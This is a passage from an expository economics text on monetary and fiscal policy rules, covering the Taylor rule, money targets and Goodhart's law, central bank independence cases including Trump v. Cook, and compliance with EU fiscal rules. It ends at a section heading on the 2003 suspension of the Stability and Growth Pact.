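The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Nobody can observe it directly, and estimates of it change for years afterwards. *Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) confirms that the Taylor rule matches the Fed's actual interest rates from 1966 to 1979 very well when calculated from the figures officials had at the time. Those officials thought the economy had far more room to grow than it did. Their estimates of the output gap were lower than later estimates by 6 percentage points on average,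 and by 11 in 1975. Since the rule gives the gap a weight of one half, an error of 6 points lowers the recommended interest rate by 3 points. A Fed bound to the Taylor rule would therefore have made much the same mistake.

The formula's good fit over thirteen years doesn't rule out Nixon's influence, because it is weak evidence about a few months before an election. His price controls, which began in August 1971, also held down the measured inflation that goes into the formula. Still, the misreading better explains why inflation stayed high for so long, because it lasted through four presidencies, while the pressure was strongest in 1971 and 1972. In a 1979 lecture, *The Anguish of Central Banking*, Burns said the Fed had the power to stop inflation but was itself "caught up in the philosophic and political currents" of the time, which made it hard to contemplate the unemployment this would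 require.

Orphanides proposed a rule that does not use the output gap. The central bank changes its interest rate by half the difference between forecast growth in total spending and the growth it wants. If forecasters expect 6 per cent and the bank wants 4, it raises the rate by 1 percentage point. The rule's weakness is that mistakes accumulate, because each change starts from the previous interest rate. When Nakamura and colleagues ran the rule from 1992, starting each change from the rate it had last prescribed, the prescribed rate soon drifted away from actual policy.

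### Money targets and Goodhart's law

In October 1979 Paul Volcker, the new chair of the Fed, announced that it would control the growth of the money supply and let interest rates move as far as that required. This was close to what Friedman had recommended. Interest rates approached 20 per cent, and unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in late 1982. Indebted farmers drove tractors to the Fed's headquarters, and home builders sent it pieces of timber in the post. Volcker did not give in, and inflation fell from over 14 per cent in early 1980 to about 3 per cent in 1983.

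The money target itself did not survive. It depends on the identity

money × velocity = total spending

where velocity is how many times a year the average dollar changes hands. If velocity is steady, holding money growth to 5 per cent holds spending growth to 5 per cent as well. In 1982, the Fed wanted M1, which is mainly cash and current accounts, to grow by 2.5 to 5.5 per cent. It grew by more than 8 per cent, yet total spending rose by less than 4 per cent, because velocity had fallen. Banks had begun to offer current accounts that paid interest, and people left more of their savings in them. Friedman warned that the extra money would bring inflation back, but it didn't. The Fed played down M1 from October 1982 and stopped setting a target for it in 1987.

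Britain had already had a similar experience after 1971, when the Bank of England removed its limits on bank lending and planned to control money through interest rates, relying on a relationship its economists had estimated from earlier data. But banks that were now free to compete raised the rates they paid on deposits, and money grew rapidly however high interest rates went. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, concluded in a 1975 conference paper that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is Goodhart's law. It resembles the Lucas critique, since in both cases people change their behaviour when policy changes, but it adds that some of them may be trying to get round the control.

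The "corset", a set of penalties that the Bank used on and off from 1973 to 1980, shows how this happens. A bank had to pay if its interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing companies' short-term debts, which investors could hold instead of deposits. Credit kept growing, but the official measure of money no longer captured it.

Margaret Thatcher's government nevertheless made that measure, sterling M3, the centre of its economic plan in March 1980, with a target of 7 to 11 per cent growth for the first year. After it abolished the corset in June, the hidden lending returned to the banks' books, and sterling M3 grew by around 19 per cent. Inflation still fell, from 18 per cent in 1980 to below 5 per cent in 1983, while unemployment passed three million. The government suspended the target in October 1985. Canada had a similar experience. "We didn't abandon the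 monetary aggregates, they abandoned us," said Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada.

In both countries the policy succeeded even though the formula failed, because the authorities were willing to keep interest rates high through a deep recession. Volcker's policy does not fit the Taylor rule either. According to Nakamura and colleagues, interest rates differed from the rule by about 4.5 percentage points on average during his eight years, and by more than 8 points in 1982, when he kept them very high despite the recession. They argue that the Fed had lost so much credibility that it had to be stricter than a sensible formula would suggest. The money targets may still have helped politically, since Volcker could present punishing interest rates as a by-product of controlling the money supply.

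### Why the Bundesbank could miss its targets

The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, announced money targets every year from the end of 1974 and missed them about half the time. Yet German inflation averaged only about 3 per cent until the euro replaced the mark in 1999, and few people doubted that the bank would keep it low.

One reason is that the Bundesbank published the arithmetic behind each target. It added together the price rise it would accept, the expected growth of the economy's capacity and an allowance for changes in velocity. For example, 2 per cent for prices, 2.5 for capacity and 0.5 for velocity would give a target of 5 per cent. When money grew faster than that, the bank could explain which part had gone wrong, and people could check the explanation against the inflation that followed. In *What Does the Bundesbank Target?* (1997), Ben Bernanke and Ilian Mihov found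 that forecasts of money growth had little effect on the bank's interest rates once they allowed for forecasts of inflation. In practice, the bank was aiming at inflation and used its money targets to explain its decisions.

The Bundesbank had strong legal independence under an act of 1957, but parliament could have amended that act by an ordinary majority. Public opinion made amending it politically dangerous, in a country where inflation had wiped out savings after both world wars. In 1997, the finance minister, Theo Waigel, tried to revalue the bank's gold reserves and use the gain to reduce that year's deficit, which would have helped Germany qualify for the euro. The Bundesbank objected publicly, the public sided with the bank, and the government backed down within days.

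Public support did not always protect the Bundesbank. In 1990, Chancellor Helmut Kohl overruled its advice on the rate for converting East German money into marks, because reunification was even more popular than the bank. The bank responded with high interest rates. In 1992, the money supply grew by more than 9 per cent, above the target limit of 5.5 per cent, but inflation returned to about 2 per cent within a few years. The German case fits Posen's view that independence needs defenders, although here they included ordinary savers as well as the financial sector.

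### New Zealand's contract

New Zealand had no such tradition. Its inflation averaged more than 10 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s, and its governments routinely told the central bank what to do. The Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made price stability the bank's main objective and required the finance minister and the governor to sign a public agreement defining it. The first agreement, signed in 1990, set a target of 0 to 2 per cent inflation by the end of 1992. The minister could dismiss a governor who performed inadequately.

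The arrangement is the closest real equivalent to Walsh's contract, though the penalty was dismissal rather than a fine that rose with inflation. Officials considered linking the governor's pay to inflation but dropped the idea, partly because the public would have seen a governor earn a bonus while people lost their jobs. The agreement listed shocks that could excuse a miss, such as a change in indirect taxes or a natural disaster. The government could also override the objective for up to a year, but only by a published order. No government used this power. Lohmann's model predicts this result for a well-designed override, but it would also have occurred if governments had agreed with the bank.

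Inflation fell to about 1 per cent by the end of 1991, and unemployment rose to about 11 per cent. The first real test of the contract came in 1995 and 1996, when underlying inflation went slightly above 2 per cent. The minister did not dismiss the governor, Don Brash, and after the 1996 election a new coalition widened the target range to 0 to 3 per cent.

The government changed the target as soon as it became awkward, but inflation stayed low, which suggests that the institution mattered more than the exact number. Enforcing the contract strictly would have meant losing a competent governor over a few tenths of a percentage point, and the government made the change openly, through the procedure the law prescribed. Both main parties had supported the Act, so nobody expected an election to undo it.

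### Looking through inflation after 2020

By 2020, the Fed's main problem was that inflation was too low. It had usually fallen short of the 2 per cent goal the Fed adopted in 2012. With interest rates near zero, the Fed couldn't cut them much further in a recession, so it wanted people to expect somewhat higher inflation later, which would immediately lower the real cost of borrowing. In August 2020, it announced that after periods of inflation below 2 per cent it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent for some time. It also said it would respond to shortfalls of employment from its maximum level rather than to deviations in either direction.

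This is a time-inconsistency problem in reverse, because the bank has to promise inflation that it will not want when the time comes. The promise was also vague. The Fed never said over what period it would average inflation, so outsiders could not tell when it was breaking its promise. After five years at 1.5 per cent, for example, one year at 4.5 per cent would bring the average to 2 per cent, but so would five years at 2.5 per cent.

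Then the pandemic shifted demand from services to goods, and prices rose much faster than the Fed had intended. The Fed had said it would keep interest rates near zero until employment reached its maximum and inflation was on course to exceed 2 per cent for a time. It first raised rates in March 2022, when consumer prices were nearly 8 per cent higher than a year before. Nakamura and colleagues calculate that early that year the interest rate was 11.25 percentage points below what the Taylor rule prescribed, by far the largest gap since their data begin in 1965. The framework probably contributed to the delay, but it can't be the main cause, since the European Central Bank had no such framework and waited until July to raise rates. Nakamura and colleagues cite research attributing the delay to an overly optimistic estimate of full employment, as in the 1970s.

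The outcome was very different from that of the 1970s. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022 and fell quickly, without a recession, over the next year as the Fed raised rates above 5 per cent. Professional forecasters barely changed their expectations for inflation over the next ten years.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that credibility explains this. They compared central banks that made most of their rate increases before July 2022 with those that made most of them later:

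| | Average rise in interest rate (points) | Average rise in inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early to raise rates | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Late to raise rates | 4.2 | 5.9 |

Central banks that raised rates early tended to have worse records on inflation. Average inflation from 1990 to 2019 accounts for about two-thirds of the variation across countries in how much central banks had raised rates by July 2022. One explanation is that a bank with a poor record has to fight both the shock and the public's fear that inflation will last, while a trusted bank can "look through" a temporary shock, letting prices rise once without reacting strongly.

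Part of the pattern in this comparison would appear even if credibility made no difference, because central banks raise rates more when inflation is worse, and many early movers, such as Hungary and Poland, were more exposed to rising food and energy prices. The stability of long-term inflation expectations in the United States is better evidence, though these were the expectations of professionals rather than of the workers and shopkeepers who set wages and prices.

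If the argument is right, a record of keeping promises lets a central bank depart from a formula when following it would do harm, but doing so reduces the trust that makes such departures possible. Nakamura and colleagues doubt that the same approach would work again while people still remember the last inflation, and they think simple rules may be close to ideal for banks with modest credibility. In August 2025, the Fed dropped the promise to make up for past low inflation and the language about shortfalls, but kept the 2 per cent goal.

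### Turkey's paper independence

Turkey had an inflation target of 5 per cent and a central bank law that made price stability the bank's main goal. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, and since 2018 he had been able to appoint the governor by himself. In March 2021, two days after the bank raised its interest rate to 19 per cent, he dismissed Naci Ağbal, the third governor he had removed in less than two years.

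The new governor cut the rate to 14 per cent between September and December, and the lira lost more than 40 per cent of its value against the dollar that year. Official inflation peaked at about 85 per cent in October 2022, when the bank was still cutting rates. Savers moved into dollars and gold, and the government had to promise to compensate them for exchange-rate losses if they kept their money in lira.

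After winning the 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed a more orthodox finance minister and governor, and by March 2024 the bank had raised its rate to 50 per cent. Inflation was still about 31 per cent at the end of 2025. The 5 per cent inflation target had been in place throughout, but it had no effect because people knew that Erdoğan, who could dismiss the governor, did not care about it. As a result, the bank's later leaders had to set much higher interest rates than Ağbal had.

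### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Fed has stronger legal protection than Turkey's central bank, though that protection took time to have much effect. Kovner recounts that when Congress redesigned the Fed in 1935, the Fed's chair, Marriner Eccles, wanted the president to control monetary policy, while the treasury secretary thought the Fed should be like the Supreme Court. Congress gave the seven governors staggered fourteen-year terms and let the president remove them only "for cause". The governors share decisions on interest rates with the heads of the regional Federal Reserve banks, whom the president doesn't appoint. A president can therefore reshape the Fed only slowly through appointments, unless he can also dismiss officials.

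Donald Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, announced in August 2025 that he was firing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. A housing official had accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Jerome Powell, then chair, was accused of misleading Congress. According to the ABA Journal, both denied wrongdoing and accused Trump of trying to take control of the central bank.

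Cook sued, and the lower courts let her keep working. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on her case and on a second one that made hers more important. In the second, it overturned a 1935 precedent and held, six to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the same now probably applies to members of dozens of similar agencies.

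In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court made an exception for the Fed, voting five to four to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. Parts of the majority opinion read like a paper on time inconsistency. The majority recounted that Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and that it then realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to someone else. The majority also argued that weak protection from removal would affect policy even if no president ever used it to fire anyone, because a governor who knew that any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal would have that in mind when voting.

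The practical holdings are narrower. Courts may review a president's reasons, the threshold for "cause" is substantial, and a governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Trump had not given Cook that chance, which was enough to decide the case. The majority did not define "cause" or say whether the allegations against Cook would qualify.

The legal basis for the exception is also disputed. The majority based it on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had shielded from presidential control. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reports that Justice Elena Kagan had called this reasoning a "puzzle" when the Court first hinted at it in a 2025 order, because the Fed's independence has the same legal basis as that of the other agencies. She nevertheless joined the majority in Cook's case.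 Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Congress could also remove the protection by amending the law.

The history the majority relied on is only partly reassuring, because the Second Bank's legal independence did not protect it from a popular president. The law protected the bank's directors from Andrew Jackson, but in 1832 he vetoed the renewal of its charter, presented the bank as a tool of the rich and easily won re-election.

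Meanwhile, Trump gained influence in the ordinary way, by appointment. Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell as chair in 2026 and faced high inflation at his first policy meeting in June (Scripps News, *Warsh faces first big test as Fed chair with markets watching closely*, 2026). Powell stayed on as a governor, which denied Trump another seat to fill. Williams thought this could lead to a kind of power struggle the Fed had not seen for a generation (*Who really controls the Fed board?*, 2026).

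The ruling allowed Trump to try again to remove Cook, and in October he set up a committee of inquiry, which PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) describes as his latest effort to fire her. Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other people he had chosen for government posts. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, and Cook refused to attend, as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports. Officials had already warned her in a letter of 3 November that the committee might hold her absence against her. The hearing is set for 14 December. If Trump then dismisses her, the courts will have to decide what counts as cause.

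## How often fiscal rules are kept and whether they work

A fiscal rule binds an elected government directly, without an independent institution such as a central bank in between. Governments exceed the limits these rules set almost as often as they respect them. A broken rule may still be useful, because the government might have borrowed even more without it.

### Compliance in the European Union

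The most detailed record covers the European Union (EU), whose Stability and Growth Pact has limited members' deficits and debts since the late 1990s. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission (the EU's executive), compares each country's budget with the Pact's four main numerical rules. Its *Compliance Tracker* now covers 1998 to 2025. A country passes or fails each rule each year, and its score is the share of these tests it passes.

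| Rule | A country passed until 2024 if | A country passes from 2025 if |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | The deficit was at most 3% of GDP, or at most 3.5% for a single year | The same |
| Debt | Debt was below 60% of GDP, or the excess over 60% shrank by a twentieth a year on average over three years | Debt is at most 60% of GDP, or falls by at least 0.5 points (1 point if it exceeds 90%) |
| Structural balance | The balance met the country's medium-term objective, or improved by 0.5% of GDP | The structural deficit is at most 1.5% of GDP, or the balance before interest improves by 0.4 points (0.25 for countries with extra time) |
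| Expenditure | Spending grew no faster than the economy's long-run capacity, less a margin for countries that still had to adjust | Spending grows no faster than the limit that EU ministers set for the country |

The debt test became easier for some countries and harder for others. A country with debt of 100 per cent of GDP used to have to lower that ratio by about 2 percentage points a year and now has to lower it by 1. A country at 64 per cent used to have to lower it by about 0.2 points and now has to lower it by 0.5. A change in a country's score after 2024 may therefore come from the new test rather than from its budget.

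The secretariat deliberately ignores the exceptions that EU law allows, so its tracker measures whether a budget stayed within the numerical limits, not whether the government broke the law. A country that ran a 7 per cent deficit in 2020 fails the deficit test, even though the EU had activated its escape clause because of the pandemic. The Commission's guide to the rules is more than 100 pages long, and the secretariat's economists explain in a VoxEU column that establishing formal compliance takes a lot of political judgement because the Pact leaves officials so much discretion.

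A country's formal status may be a poor guide to its past behaviour. In November 2026, the Commission assessed draft budgets for 2027 from 17 euro-area countries and found eight compliant, including those of France and Italy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). It judged the Netherlands and Luxembourg to be at risk of "material non-compliance". In the secretariat's data for 1998 to 2019, however, Luxembourg has one of the best records, while France and Italy have two of the worst. The verdicts don't contradict the data, since the Commission was judging plans for a single year under the new rules.

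Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, give the scores for the 28 countries that were members before Britain left:

| Share of cases in which countries complied | 1998–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit rule | 67% | 33% | 77% | 64% |
| Debt rule | 80% | 59% | 61% | 69% |
| Structural balance rule | 43% | 34% | 56% | 46% |
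| Expenditure rule | 31% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| All four | 55% | 42% | 61% | 55% |

Adding the first two pandemic years left the average slightly above half. Some of the early scores are hypothetical, because the Pact gained its structural balance rule only in 2005 and its expenditure rule in 2011, and many of the countries joined the EU after 1998. Compliance with the expenditure rule was higher after the EU introduced it. The rule may have had some effect, but lenders and the EU were also pressing many governments to cut spending in those years.

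The deficit rule is easiest to keep in a boom, when it does least to restrain spending. Tax receipts rise and the deficit shrinks, so a government can meet the rule while increasing its spending faster than it can sustain. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80 per cent of EU countries met the deficit and debt rules, but very few kept spending growth in line with the economy's underlying growth. When the recession came, the deficits that had looked safe grew quickly. In 2024, with unemployment at a record low, governments again spent their unexpected revenue instead of reducing deficits further (European Fiscal Board, 2025).

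Compliance also varies widely between countries. Luxembourg, Sweden, Denmark, Bulgaria, Finland, Ireland and Estonia passed at least two-thirds of their tests up to 2019, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France passed a third or fewer. Countries that failed more often tended to miss by more. Countries with debts above 90 per cent of GDP complied in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for those with debts below 60 per cent. Causation probably runs both ways, since repeated deficits build up debt and a large debt makes the debt test harder to pass.

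### The record worldwide

By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, more than twice as many as in 2000. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an IMF study by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), found that between 2004 and 2024 countries exceeded their deficit limits 47 per cent of the time and their debt limits 44 per cent of the time.

Such figures overstate how often governments break their rules. Some limits apply only from a future date, so a country can lawfully exceed them until then, and others exclude investment or local government. If a government has invoked an escape clause, exceeding the limit is not a breach. *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) puts average compliance at about 60 per cent.

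Before the pandemic, governments rarely used escape clauses. An average of fewer than two were active each year from 2010 to 2019. In 2020 the number jumped to 52, and more than 80 per cent of countries with deficit limits exceeded them. Alonso and colleagues consider this flexibility a success, because governments could support their economies quickly. Governments were slower to return to the rules, and 36 clauses were still active in 2023 and 10 in 2024. In the West African Economic and Monetary Union, governments suspended their common rules in April 2020 and have never formally restored them.

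More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed at least one between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets. Even so, about 40 per cent of rich countries and 60 per cent of developing ones still exceeded their deficit limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 per cent of GDP.

Alonso and colleagues also estimated how long such excesses last. If a country is above its deficit limit, about 58 per cent of the excess remains a year later. For a country whose deficit normally equals its limit, an excess of 1.9 per cent of GDP would shrink to 1.1 after one year, 0.6 after two and 0.2 after four. Excess debt shrinks much more slowly, with 87 per cent remaining after a year and about a quarter after ten.

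### Whether a broken rule changes behaviour

A compliance rate doesn't show what governments would have done without the rule. Suppose two countries each have a deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP. The first runs deficits of 4 per cent but would run 6 per cent without the limit. The second would run 2 per cent with or without it. The second always complies, but the rule has reduced borrowing only in the first, which breaks it every year. The rate also depends on how strict the limit is, so a legislature could achieve perfect compliance by setting the limit at 20 per cent. In Halac and Yared's model, the best limit is sometimes one that governments occasionally break.

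In *National Numerical Fiscal Rules* (2015), Wolf Heinrich Reuter studied 23 national rules in eleven EU countries and found that governments complied in only about half of the years. But after a year in which a government broke a rule, the deficit, debt or spending that the rule covered tended to move back towards the limit. This suggests that governments use the limit as a benchmark even when they miss it. Some of this movement would happen without any rule, however, because unusually large deficits tend to shrink as recessions end.

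Comparing countries with and without fiscal rules has the same problem as comparing central banks, because voters who dislike public debt may be the reason for both the rule and the small deficits. Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter looked for signs of this in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018), a meta-regression of thirty studies. Overall, the studies found that rules restrain borrowing, but the effect was much weaker in those that did most to rule out reverse causation.

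Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud tried to isolate the effect of rules in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* (2020), which covers 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. Countries tend to copy their neighbours, and when a country adopts a rule for that reason, the rule is a weaker sign of its own voters' attitude to debt. Caselli and Reynaud therefore used the spread of rules in each region to predict which countries would have them, and compared budgets using that prediction. Countries with rules had smaller deficits in a simple comparison, but the difference disappeared with this method. They did find an effect on budgets when they replaced the presence of a rule with an index of how well designed it was.

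The method works only if neighbours' rules affect a country's budget solely by making the country more likely to adopt a rule itself. But neighbours also share recessions, export markets and lenders, which affect budgets directly. In *Do Binding Fiscal Rules Enhance Fiscal Stability?*, López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou (2024) report that the result for well-designed rules loses statistical significance when European countries are left out, perhaps because most of the strongest rules are in Europe.

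López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou, by contrast, found that complying with a fiscal rule could improve a country's budget even if the rule lacked a strong legal basis or independent monitoring. They used the EU compliance data, again using the behaviour of similar countries nearby to deal with reverse causation, and also followed countries before and after they first complied. Keeping the deficit rule improved the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments), but keeping the debt or expenditure rule made no difference.

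The finding that countries complying with the deficit rule have better primary balances is partly circular, because a country complies by keeping its deficit small, which usually means a better primary balance. It therefore shows less about whether the rule caused the improvement than do studies that compare countries with and without one.

The clearest evidence that a rule can change behaviour comes from Italian towns. In 1999 Italy's central government imposed limits on municipal budgets, and in 2001 it relaxed them for towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just below and just above that size in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (2016). A town of 4,900 people is much like one of 5,100, and neither chose its own rule, so differences in local attitudes to debt should not distort the comparison. Mayors also earn more in towns above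 5,000, which could affect how they govern. But that pay difference existed before 2001 too, so the researchers measured how much the difference between the two groups' budgets changed when the limits changed.

Towns under the looser rules went from roughly balanced budgets to deficits of about 2 per cent of their total budget, mainly because they lowered taxes. The effect was larger where the mayor could stand for re-election. The tight limits had therefore been restraining deficits, which towns perhaps run for the political reasons that advocates of rules suspect.

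But Italian towns answer to a central government that can impose a limit and punish those who break it. National governments mostly have to enforce their own limits, which is where McCallum thought commitment was weakest. The method also measures the effect only in towns with close to 5,000 inhabitants. The study shows that an enforced rule can work, but it is weak evidence about a rule that a parliament can suspend whenever it wants.

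In *Heterogeneous Effects of Fiscal Rules* (2021), Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender estimated what the distribution of EU governments' deficits would have looked like without the 3 per cent limit and compared it with the actual one. The actual distribution had more deficits close to 3 per cent, fewer that were much larger, and fewer large surpluses. The limit apparently moved governments towards 3 per cent from both sides, so some that would otherwise have borrowed less may have treated 3 per cent as an acceptable amount to borrow.

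This differs from the theory of caps described earlier, in which actors who want to stay below the cap ignore it. Larch and Santacroce found a similar pattern after the EU introduced a tolerance in 2011, treating a country as broadly compliant if it missed its structural balance or expenditure target by no more than 0.5 per cent of GDP. Among countries that missed these targets between 2013 and 2016, the average shortfall moved towards 0.5 per cent. Many governments seem to have treated the tolerance as part of their allowance.

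A rule may also reassure lenders before it has changed any budget. By 2024, about 40 per cent of countries with fiscal rules had a correction mechanism, which sets out what the government must do after exceeding its limit. Acalin and colleagues compared countries that adopted detailed mechanisms with weighted averages of otherwise similar countries. The extra interest the adopters paid, relative to a safe borrower, was about 0.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison countries after six months and 0.75 points lower after a year. Lenders seem to have expected the mechanisms to matter, but governments often announce other reforms at the same time, and lenders may have been responding to those.

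### Creative accounting

Deficits can cluster just below 3 per cent because governments borrow less or because they report less of what they borrow. Budgets for 1997 largely determined which countries could adopt the euro. That year, France Télécom, the state telephone company, paid the French government about 0.5 per cent of GDP to take over the company's future pension costs. The payment reduced that year's deficit and helped France meet the 3 per cent limit, but taxpayers would be paying for the pensions for decades.

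Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti's *Good, Bad or Ugly?* (2004) models a government that faces a fiscal limit and can cut its real deficit or use accounting tricks. How much it does of each depends on how transparent the budget is and how much breaking the rule would damage its reputation.

Suppose a government has to reduce its reported deficit by 1.5 per cent of GDP to meet a limit. It loses *r*² units of political support by making real cuts of *r* points, and 2*t*² units by using accounting tricks worth *t* points, because people are more likely to notice large tricks. It loses 2 units if it breaks the rule openly. The way to comply that loses the least support is to make 1 point of real cuts and use tricks for the other 0.5 points. The government then loses 1.5 units in total, which is less than it would lose by breaking the rule, so it complies.

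In a recession, real cuts might hurt four times as much. The least painful way to comply is then 0.5 points of cuts and 1 point of tricks. The pain totals 3, which is more than the penalty for an open breach, so the government breaks the rule. If the penalty were 4, it would comply, but mostly through tricks.

In this example, auditing that doubles the cost of tricks raises real cuts in a normal year from 1 point to 1.2. But if auditing makes tricks impossible, complying costs 2.25, and the government prefers to break the rule openly and cut nothing. Stricter auditing can therefore reduce compliance unless the penalty for a breach also rises.

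Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff looked for such tricks in the accounts of the fifteen countries then in the EU. Their *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?* (2006) uses the identity

increase in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

If a government reports a deficit of 25 billion but its debt rises by 40 billion, the stock-flow adjustment is 15 billion. Such a gap can be legitimate. A government may borrow to buy shares, which doesn't count towards the deficit because it receives an asset in return, or a fall in its currency may increase the value of its foreign debt. But a government can also cover a state company's losses and record the payment as a purchase of shares.

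Honest adjustments should not become larger just because a country is in danger of breaking a deficit rule. Von Hagen and Wolff found that, once the Pact applied, governments tended to use adjustments in place of reported deficits. As Milesi-Ferretti's model would predict, the tendency was especially strong for the part of the deficit caused by recessions, when real cuts are hardest to make. Although the data can't identify which individual transactions were tricks, they show that falling deficits under the Pact exaggerate how much governments reduced their borrowing, so deficit figures need checking against debt.

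### Revised estimates of the structural balance

Compliance with a structural balance rule can change years later without any trickery. The correction for the state of the economy is itself an estimate. Leaving aside one-off items, a typical EU formula is roughly

structural balance = budget balance − 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is what the Fed misjudged in the 1970s. Suppose a country has a deficit of 2 per cent of GDP, and economists think its output is 1 per cent below what the economy can sustain. Its structural deficit is then 1.5 per cent, just low enough to pass the current test. If they later decide that output was 1 per cent above the sustainable level, the structural deficit becomes 2.5 per cent, and the country would have failed unless it had improved its finances enough that year.

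Testing the yearly improvement helps only if the errors are similar in both years. Suppose the deficit falls from 3 to 2.5 per cent of GDP and economists estimate an output gap of −2 per cent in both years. The structural balance improves by 0.5 points, as the old rule required. If they later revise the second year's gap to −1 per cent, the structural improvement disappears, because the economic recovery explains the whole fall in the deficit.

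Large revisions to estimates of structural balances have happened when they mattered most. Ireland and Spain had budget surpluses in 2007, and official estimates at the time suggested their underlying finances were sound. After their property booms collapsed, economists concluded that both economies had been running far above a sustainable level and that Ireland had had a large structural deficit. *Cyclical Adjustment in Fiscal Rules* (2014), by the Bundesbank economist Gerhard Kempkes, found a more general bias. For fifteen EU countries, the first estimates tended to make the economy look weaker than later ones did, so structural balances initially looked better than they were.

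The secretariat scores budgets after the event, so no government may have been able to recognise some of the failures it records at the time. Low compliance with the structural balance rule therefore reflects poor estimates as well as a lack of discipline.

The EU's 2024 reform put more emphasis on spending, which governments control more directly than deficits. But the new spending measure excludes the effect of tax changes, so someone has to estimate how much revenue each change raised or lost. The European Fiscal Board has warned that the measure still depends on estimates even after the final spending figures are known, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). So a government and the Commission can agree on how much the country spent but disagree about whether it stayed within its limit.

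## The European Stability and Growth Pact, 1997 to 2026

Countries that share a currency have an extra reason to limit one another's borrowing. A government with its own currency bears most of the cost of borrowing too much, because its interest rates rise and its currency falls. In a currency union, the other members bear part of that cost. Their banks hold the borrowing government's bonds, and if it nears default, there is pressure on the other governments to lend it money and on the common central bank to buy its debt.

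The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which laid down the plan for the euro, bars the European Central Bank from lending to governments and says that no member is liable for another's debts. This promise not to rescue governments has the same weakness as a promise never to build levees. Once a default threatens banks across the union, a rescue looks cheaper than a refusal, and lenders know this in advance. In 2010, euro members and the IMF lent Greece €110 billion. The treaty also set limits on deficits and debt, which were meant to keep governments from reaching that point.

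Countries had to meet the limits to join the euro, and Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, worried that governments would relax after joining. In November 1995 he proposed a "stability pact" with automatic fines. Other governments, led by France, insisted that ministers vote on each step. EU leaders adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in Amsterdam in June 1997, and it included both the fines and the votes.

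### Where the numbers came from

The 3 per cent limit on deficits dates back to Paris in 1981, when François Mitterrand, the new president, wanted a simple figure to help him resist his ministers' spending demands. Guy Abeille, an official in the budget ministry, later recalled that he and a colleague came up with 3 per cent of GDP in less than an hour, without using any economic theory. The 60 per cent limit on debt was close to the average debt of the countries negotiating the treaty.

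The two figures do fit together under one assumption. If a government runs the same deficit every year, its debt ratio eventually settles near

deficit ratio ÷ growth rate of GDP in money terms

A sustained deficit of 3 per cent of GDP eventually leads to debt of about 60 per cent of GDP if growth is 5 per cent, but about 100 per cent if growth is only 3 per cent. Growth in much of the euro area has often been nearer 3 per cent, so a government could respect the deficit limit for decades and end up far above the debt limit.

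### From report to fine

Article 126 of the EU's main treaty sets out the excessive deficit procedure. The Commission starts each step, but the Council, here made up of the member states' finance ministers, makes most of the decisions.

| Paragraph of Article 126 | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A report examines a country that exceeds a limit or may do so | Commission |
| 6 | The country is found to have an excessive deficit | Council |
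| 7 | The country receives recommendations and a deadline | Council |
| 8 | The country is found not to have taken effective action | Council |
| 9 | The country receives formal notice to take specific measures (euro members only) | Council |
| 11 | The country faces sanctions, including fines (euro members only) | Council |

The country concerned has no vote, and only euro members vote on cases involving another euro member. A decision needs a qualified majority, currently 55 per cent of the voting countries representing 65 per cent of their combined population. Many cases end early. The European Commission's *Report prepared in accordance with Article 126(3) of the Treaty* (2026) examined Bulgaria, Germany, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia, but only Bulgaria entered the procedure.

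Under the original Pact, a euro member that ignored a formal notice had to deposit 0.2 per cent of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which its deficit exceeded 3 per cent, up to 0.5 per cent of GDP in total. A country with a deficit of 5 per cent would have deposited 0.4 per cent of its GDP. If it had not corrected the deficit within two years, it would normally have lost the money.

### The suspension of 2003

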